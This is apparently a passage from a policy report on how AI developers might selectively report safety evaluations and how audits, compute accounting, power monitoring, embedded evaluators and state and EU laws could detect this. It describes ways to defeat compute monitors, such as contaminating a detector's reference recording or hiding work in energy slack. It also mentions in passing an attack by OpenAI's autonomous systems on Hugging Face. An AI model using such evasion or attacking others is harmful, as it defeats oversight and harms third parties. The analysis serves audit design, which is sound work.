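Some evaluations never appear as separate jobs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which breaks down the computing behind the speech model Moshi, counts tests that ran periodically during training. A scheduler would probably list only the training job, even if that job had tested hundreds of checkpoints.

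Cloud providers, like bookmakers, have a good reason to keep complete records, because they want to be paid for every hour of computing. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), they can probably tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) and measure how much computing a customer used. They largely can't tell which model a customer ran without looking at confidential code or data. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers share information. This wouldn't cover a developer's own data centres.

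### Matching the records in both directions

Financial auditors compare a company's books with outside records in both directions, and Zhao and colleagues recommend the same for AI logs. The auditor first looks for each log entry in an independent record, which can expose invented runs, and then looks for each entry of that record in the log, which can expose missing ones.

Suppose a cloud company controls the gateway to all of a developer's models, and the developer's log contains three runs of the 200-prompt test.

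| Developer's log | Gateway's record | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1 on checkpoint A, 09:00 | 200 calls to A from 09:00 | Match |
| Run 2 on checkpoint B, 11:00 | 200 calls to B from 11:00 | Match |
| Run 3 on checkpoint B, 14:00 | Nothing | Invented run, or one that bypassed the gateway |
| Nothing | 200 calls to C from 16:00 | Possible missing run |

An auditor who started only from the log would never learn about checkpoint C. The 200 calls are only a lead, because a customer trying out the model could have made them. The auditor would have to ask the developer for the prompts, and the developer might refuse or might already have deleted them.

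Real records rarely match this neatly, because a failed call may be retried and an agent can make dozens of calls on a single task. The testing software can simplify the matching by attaching a run number to every call, which the gateway then stores. Anyone hiding a run would leave the number off, so the auditor could focus on the calls without one.

Acharya applies two-way matching to spending by comparing the bill expected from the gateway's records with the provider's actual invoice. In an invented example, 7.4% of an invoice had no match in the gateway's records. Price changes explained 1.1 percentage points, timing 0.8 and unused reserved capacity 1.5. The remaining 4.0 points came from a team that had bypassed the gateway and paid a provider with a company card.

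Acharya also tested the method on 20,000 simulated business transactions. It estimated the spending that had bypassed the gateway to within 0.24 percentage points of the true figure. The simulation shows that the arithmetic works, but Acharya chose its settings and no company has tried the method. The ordinary discrepancies in the invented invoice added up to 3.4%. An auditor would have to explain all of them before they could detect a small hidden amount.

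### How much a compute account can miss

Auditors could apply the same idea to a developer's chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer produces a receipt for each piece of work and shows that the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centres. If they do, the developer had no computing time left for anything else.

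The GPU-hours an auditor can account for will never exactly match the total the developer had available. Suppose the developer's chips provided 1,000,000 GPU-hours, about three weeks' work for 2,000 GPUs, and the auditor can account for all but 0.5% of them. If an evaluation run takes half a GPU-hour, the developer could have made 10,000 unreported runs with the remaining 5,000 GPU-hours.

The Shanghai records suggest that this example is realistic. In the newer of the two clusters, evaluations made up 92.9% of the jobs but used only 0.8% of the GPU time, so an error of 0.5% would equal more than half of the time spent on evaluations. The average evaluation there may have used more than half a GPU-hour, but it can't have used more than about five, even if the cluster was never idle, so an error of 5,000 GPU-hours could still hide at least a thousand evaluations. For Moshi, evaluation took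 a larger share of the computing, 7.2%, but the same 0.5% error could still hide about one evaluation in fourteen.

A large training run is much harder to leave out of the log unnoticed. On the Japanese cluster, 13.6% of the jobs that used 17 to 32 machines ran for more than a week. With eight GPUs in each machine, even the smallest such job would have used about 23,000 GPU-hours, more than four times the unexplained amount.

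Fine-tuning can take far less compute than training a whole model. Konishi and colleagues adapted a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs in 28 minutes, using a method that trains only a small set of added weights. At 3.8 GPU-hours each, 5,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about 1,300 such variants. A compute account could therefore reveal a whole model that a developer had trained and abandoned, but miss many fine-tuned copies and the tests on them.

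The margin also grows with the developer's total compute. At the same error rate, a company with 100 million GPU-hours to account for would have 500,000 unexplained hours, enough for more than twenty of those week-long jobs. It still couldn't hide a run the size of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022 that took 1.08 million GPU-hours to train.

A developer may not even need unexplained hours. Bills and schedulers usually record how long a job held its chips, which can be much longer than the chips spent working. The Japanese project's single-machine jobs spent 69.2% of their GPU time below 20% utilisation. Staff could run an extra evaluation inside one of these jobs without adding anything to the total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives a formula that takes utilisation into account:

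computing used = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An auditor can count chips and hours, but utilisation is normally measured by software on the machines. If the developer being audited owns the machines, it supplies the utilisation figure, which is the most useful one for finding an extra run.

### What researchers have managed to detect

Most research on checking compute use is meant to support treaties or laws that would limit large training runs. Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips log their activity for later inspection. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Shavit (2023) and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) also discussed having a data centre that both sides trust re-run part of a declared job to confirm that it took place as described. Re-running could expose a safety test that a developer had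 declared as debugging, but it can't find a job the developer never declared.

More recent studies look for undeclared work by measuring electricity, since an inspector can attach a meter without trusting the owner's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a small, 168-million-parameter model. Kimpson then trained a detector to flag anything that looked different. On the test day, the detector caught all 188 scored periods of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

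The detector depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson used 340 five-second samples of such work to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 samples (90 seconds) recorded during model training cut detection of one hidden training run from 100% to zero. An operator could therefore disable the alarm by secretly training a model while the inspector was making the recording, and the monitor would still appear to work normally.

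For whole data centres, the evidence comes from simulations. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm in power use that large training runs produce as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised simulated runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they tried, varying the amount of work in each step, concealed up to 73% of five-minute samples, but the method still caught at least 87% of the runs over a full day. In small experiments, training this way needed roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result, so hiding would be expensive.

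These methods could help reveal an abandoned model while the developer is training it. They are much less useful for finding safety evaluations, because answering test prompts is inference, the same kind of work as answering customers, and a power meter would probably show nothing unusual.

Using electricity to measure the total amount of computing is harder still. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that the hidden work can't exceed a limit set by energy:

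hidden operations ≤ (energy the declared work might have used − energy it did use + uncertainty about overhead) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The first two terms can differ widely. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the declared type of arithmetic used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending largely on the numbers being multiplied. An operator can run the declared work on numbers that need less energy and use the saved energy for other work. In one demonstration, the team hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The theoretical maximum was 116%, which is above 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

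The limit fell to 5.9% under the most favourable assumptions, including that the inspector could repeat the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. For a developer with 1,000,000 GPU-hours, 5.9% would be 59,000 GPU-hours, almost twelve times the error in the earlier example. To account for computing to within 0.5%, an auditor would need much better evidence than a power meter provides.

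Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre through its network connections. An inspector could later demand the data behind any hash. They have published a design but haven't built the device, which is meant to stop an operator from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. It should be effective for a new model, whose files can fill terabytes, but a safety score is only a few digits, which staff could memorise or hide in ordinary traffic.

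The inspector would check a random sample of the hashes. If a fraction *p* of the records are false, the chance that *k* checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If one in a million is false, the chance is only 0.3%. Sampling is a good way to detect widespread misreporting, but an auditor looking for a single missing run has to compare all the records.

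None of these methods yet gives an outsider a complete account of a leading developer's computing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors see how companies allocate their compute. It also concludes that the level of auditing needed to rule out significant deception isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Tracing abandoned variants

Even an auditor who found every training run would have to decide which of the resulting models belonged in a safety report. The log can identify each variant by the hash of its file and by its parent, the variant from which the developer made it. Here is an invented family of models, tested on the usual 200 prompts:

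| Variant | Parent | How the developer made it | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | Initial training | Not tested |
| B | A | Safety fine-tuning | 24 |
| C | A | Safety fine-tuning on different data | 19 |
| D | B and C | Averaging the weights of B and C | 9 |
| E | D | Further fine-tuning for coding | Not tested |

Suppose the developer releases E and publishes D's score of nine harmful answers. The family record would show that nobody had tested E, and that two of the three tested variants did much worse than D. D may be safer than its parents, or its score may have been luck. Either way, readers would know to ask for a new test of E.

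The developer also needs a rule for which variants to report. A rule covering the released model and any variant given a test from a published list would work better than one covering every saved checkpoint or only "release candidates". In the example, the developer would have to report B, C, D and E. Reporting every checkpoint would produce a very long list. Konishi and colleagues designed their storage for training runs that save a checkpoint every hour. At that rate, four months of training would produce about 2,900 checkpoints, most of them never tested. Reporting only release candidates would be too loose, because the developer could decide which variants were candidates after seeing their scores.

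Staff could get round a badly worded version of this rule by describing the run on B as debugging. The rule should therefore depend on which prompts a run uses, whatever its stated purpose. For example, it could cover any run that uses more than ten of the 200 test prompts, counting reworded versions. Engineers could still check their software with dummy prompts. If they needed the real ones, they could log the reason next to the score.

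The developer could also move B to another project and publish a full report on the project that produced E. A rule that covered all descendants of A would prevent this, even if a subsidiary or contractor did the work.

Tipsters can use the same trick with social media accounts. Suppose a tipster opens 20 accounts and posts ten even-money bets on each, chosen at random. The chance that at least one account wins eight or more of its bets is about two in three. The tipster can then close the rest. Researchers who downloaded the surviving account would find a complete record with no deleted slips, but it would be worthless as evidence of skill. They would need to know that one person had run all 20 accounts. The bookmaker might know this if all the bets came from one betting account, but its public pages for individual bets wouldn't necessarily show it.

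Merging models can also hide failures. If a developer merges models B and C into D, D has its own hash, so the developer could log it as a new model with no parents and leave out the failures of B and C. The log should list every model that went into a merge and attach their results to the new one. It also needs a rule for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an older one. The older model's test results could be relevant even if the two share no weights, because the new model may have learned its bad behaviour.

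All of this relies on the developer entering the parents truthfully. If the developer had kept the data and settings, an auditor could test a claimed relationship by repeating part of the training from the parent. This would help confirm the parents in the log, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had left one out. As with test runs, a small fine-tuned variant missing from the log might leave no trace in the compute accounts.

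A strict counting rule could also lead staff to test fewer variants, since any tested variant might embarrass the company. To prevent this, the rule could require the listed tests at fixed points during training, so that skipping one would be a violation. The report could also separate early checkpoints from variants that the company considered releasing or used internally, as long as staff recorded each variant's category before they saw its score.

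## Who can see the records and who can require them

Anyone with the link could open a Stake.com slip, and a stranger who learned what @mrbanks had staked could do no harm with it. Evaluation logs are more sensitive. The log of a biological-weapons test may contain correct answers about dangerous laboratory procedures, and the log of a jailbreaking test records which tricks worked. Logs also contain private test prompts, which lose much of their value once developers can train on them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information is also commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company uses and how it trains its models.

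These are good reasons to withhold the contents of a run, but they rarely justify hiding that it took place. A developer could publish the number of runs it made and their scores, and show the full logs only to people it has vetted.

### A public count and a private log

| Reader | What they would see | What they could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public | Number of runs for each test and variant, the range of scores, and the reasons for excluding any runs | Whether the published score is one of many |
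| Vetted auditor | Every logged run in full, under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the public count matches the log and the exclusions were reasonable |
| Regulator or board committee | The auditor's unredacted report, and logs on request | Whether the redactions hid anything important |

In the earlier example, a developer made 128 runs on four checkpoints and published one number. Under this system, the developer might add to the card that the harmful rate ranged from 3% to 14% and that the published figure is the average of eight runs on the final checkpoint. An attacker would learn nothing useful from that. A competitor would learn that there were four checkpoints, unless the developer grouped the first three as "earlier versions".

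The developer could still give the auditor a shorter log than the one used for the public count. To prevent this, the developer can publish the log's root code and number of entries, and the auditor can confirm that the private copy matches both.

Even so, the public would have to trust the auditor, because outsiders couldn't repeat the check as they could repeat the betting study. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement, which is a good reason to publish as many of the numbers as possible. Readers could then see for themselves that a developer had discarded, say, nine runs out of ten, though they would still need the auditor to decide whether a faulty judge justified discarding a run.

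### What outside testers could publish before

Until recently, outside testers' contracts gave the developer a good deal of control. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from such contracts. Testers had to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. Confidential information included the output of any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI had not released by the publication date.

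Under that definition, waiting for the launch wouldn't help a tester who found alarming behaviour in a checkpoint that OpenAI later dropped, because OpenAI would never release that checkpoint. In one of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers published their findings.

Anthropic had similar powers over a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But readers can't tell from published reviews whether others were vetoed, because a vetoed review would be missing, like a tipster's deleted slip.

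These testers also saw only part of a model's history. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access like an employee's.

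### METR's six evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they also received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

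METR published its first reports under high access on 5 November. One concerns the August 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic assessed the dangers of its own models. METR saw a private version of that report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic probably didn't welcome that second conclusion, so METR seems free to publish what it concludes.

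METR's freedom to publish evidence is narrower. The other report, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Like the numbering of Telegram messages, the table lets readers see where something is missing but not what it was.

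Employee-like access should let METR's team find many unpublished runs and discarded variants, but it doesn't give them a complete list. Employees of a large company don't know about every test their colleagues run, and six visitors are likely to know about fewer. To confirm that Anthropic had reported every run of a particular test, METR would still need an outside record that no run could bypass.

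### Narrower access at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI described the actual arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each assessment at length. Two of the four assessors also published their own terms.

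| Assessor | What it examines | Records it can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards successful answers | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, with related training data and test results |
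| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected tests, a large number of past transcripts and a handful of models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

So none of the four gets every run and every discarded variant. METR comes closest, because it can sample checkpoints that OpenAI never released and set its own priorities, but only within one training run. If OpenAI had abandoned a different run after bad safety results, METR's first assessment wouldn't cover it.

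The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most important restriction for selective reporting. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about such models. If they found that an internal variant had failed a test that the released model passed, they could not tell the public. They would tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted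 findings.

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If it asked for every variant's score on a certain test and OpenAI refused, readers would at least know about the refusal.

Conversations with staff could reveal more than documents, because an engineer may remember a run that nobody logged. But Apollo can't publish what it learns in such a conversation unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. There may be no independent evidence of an unlogged run. If OpenAI also declined to attest to it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

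NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes further limits. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

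Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce likewise says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027, though the details aren't final.

### What a stronger audit would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance and mentions selective reporting under two of them. At the second level, auditors spend months with a company, see samples of its testing logs and reproduce some of its evaluations. According to the proposal, this should catch "cherry-picking of favorable evaluation results". But the auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and they can miss problems in whatever they didn't sample.

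An auditor who checks only a sample of evaluations is more likely to miss selective reporting when it affects few of them. Suppose a system card has 40 evaluations and the auditor checks ten at random. If the developer picked a favourable run for ten of the 40, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it did so for only two, the chance is 44%. Even when the sample includes one, the auditor still has to find the unfavourable runs in the log.

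Under the proposal, auditors are expected to be able to detect deliberate selective disclosure and fairly small hidden jobs only at the fourth level. This would require tamper-evident logs across all the company's computers, several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections, and rewards for staff who report unaccounted-for computing. The proposal's January 2026 estimate was that this level could be reached in late 2027 at the earliest, and only if developers and others invested heavily. The current assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI provide nothing comparable.

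A developer could also select among auditors. It might hire three, then publicise the report it liked best or rehire only the friendliest firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to prevent this, as well as disclosure of financial ties. At its third level, someone other than the company must pay the auditors. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. A public list of every audit a developer commissions, with a date for each report, would make a missing report visible.

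GovAI's September 2026 paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. A fixed schedule would make it harder to time an assessment to miss a model variant that might do badly. For now, developers can set most of the terms of such assessments themselves. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled system for funding them.

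### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to these assessments voluntarily, and so far the law requires much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When these companies release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

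A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention requirement does not cover runs that the developer never included in the documents.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that wrote "we reported every run" while hiding one might well break this rule. A developer that made no claim about completeness would be harder to prosecute. The law therefore gives more force to the precise claims Cotra wants companies to make, but doesn't require companies to make them.

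New York came closer to requiring a run log. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required large developers to record the tests and results used in their safety assessments, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. They would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The requirement covered only tests "used in" an assessment, so a developer could have argued that it hadn't used a discarded run. Later amendments largely replaced the text with provisions modelled on California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

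The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The audits could expose selective reporting if the auditors ask for complete logs. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own written policy will find nothing wrong if the policy doesn't mention unreported runs.

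The European Union's AI Act covers evaluation records most directly. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the testing process and results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The European Commission can demand further information, as well as access to a model to run its own evaluation.

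A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years, and to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, a company can't pick its most reassuring answers, but it could still draw the samples from its most reassuring run.

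None of the rules in California, New York or the EU requires a record of every evaluation run, so a developer could comply with all of them and still lack the log an auditor would need.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a single audit at its second level would cost at least that much. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

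These penalties deter developers more if someone can reveal an unlogged run. Even if no document records the run, the person who started it knows about it. SB 53 protects whistleblowing by employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

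This protection may not cover some cases of selective reporting. A contractor who ran the test may not count as a covered employee, and leaving one mediocre score out of a table may not be a violation or a substantial danger. New York's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected illegality or substantial danger to public health or safety, so it has a similar gap. The EU's general whistleblower directive includes contractors and applies to breaches of the AI Act, but withholding a run that the act didn't require anyone to record may not be a breach.

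A law or contract could close much of this gap by requiring a signed statement that the log is complete. An engineer who reported a missing run would then be exposing a false statement, not just a questionable choice about what to publish.

### Deterrence, confusion and cost

Requiring developers to disclose their runs could discourage them from testing. If every alarming result ends up in a public count or a court case, a company's lawyers may prefer that staff not look for problems. That would be worse than selective reporting, since a developer can't fix a problem it hasn't found. Drug trials continued after registration became normal, but this is only mildly reassuring, because drug companies need trials to sell their products and nobody needs an exploratory safety test to sell a model.

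Graded access reduces this risk if the public count covers only runs of listed tests, while the auditor sees the exploratory runs and can check that nobody relabelled a failed test as exploratory. Requiring the listed tests at fixed points during training would also help. Logging would probably still deter some testing, particularly tests that nobody has thought to list.

Logs can also mislead readers. One release test with 128 runs of 200 prompts produces 25,600 answers, and a journalist could report only the worst of them, just as a developer could select the best. Early checkpoints often behave badly because safety training hasn't finished, and some low scores come from broken tests, as Kirgis and colleagues found with half of the airline tasks. Even experts can disagree about how to interpret the evidence. METR reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

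Readers can misunderstand a single flattering score as well as a full log, and with only the score they have no way to correct the mistake. A short summary listing each variant's training stage, its average score and the reasons for any exclusions would prevent most misreadings. Specialists could use the full log for other details.

Cost is a stronger objection for small developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A basic audit would cost about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 6% to 12% for a start-up that takes in $5 million. The start-up may also have nobody free to answer the auditors' questions.

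The state laws largely avoid this problem by reserving their main duties for developers above the $500 million line, but a smaller company can then release a capable model without any of these duties. A reasonable compromise would be to require more companies to keep logs than to undergo audits. Logging software is cheap to run, so a small developer could record its runs automatically and file regular checkpoints with an outsider. It would pay for an audit only if a large customer or a regulator asked for one, and by then it could no longer rewrite the record.
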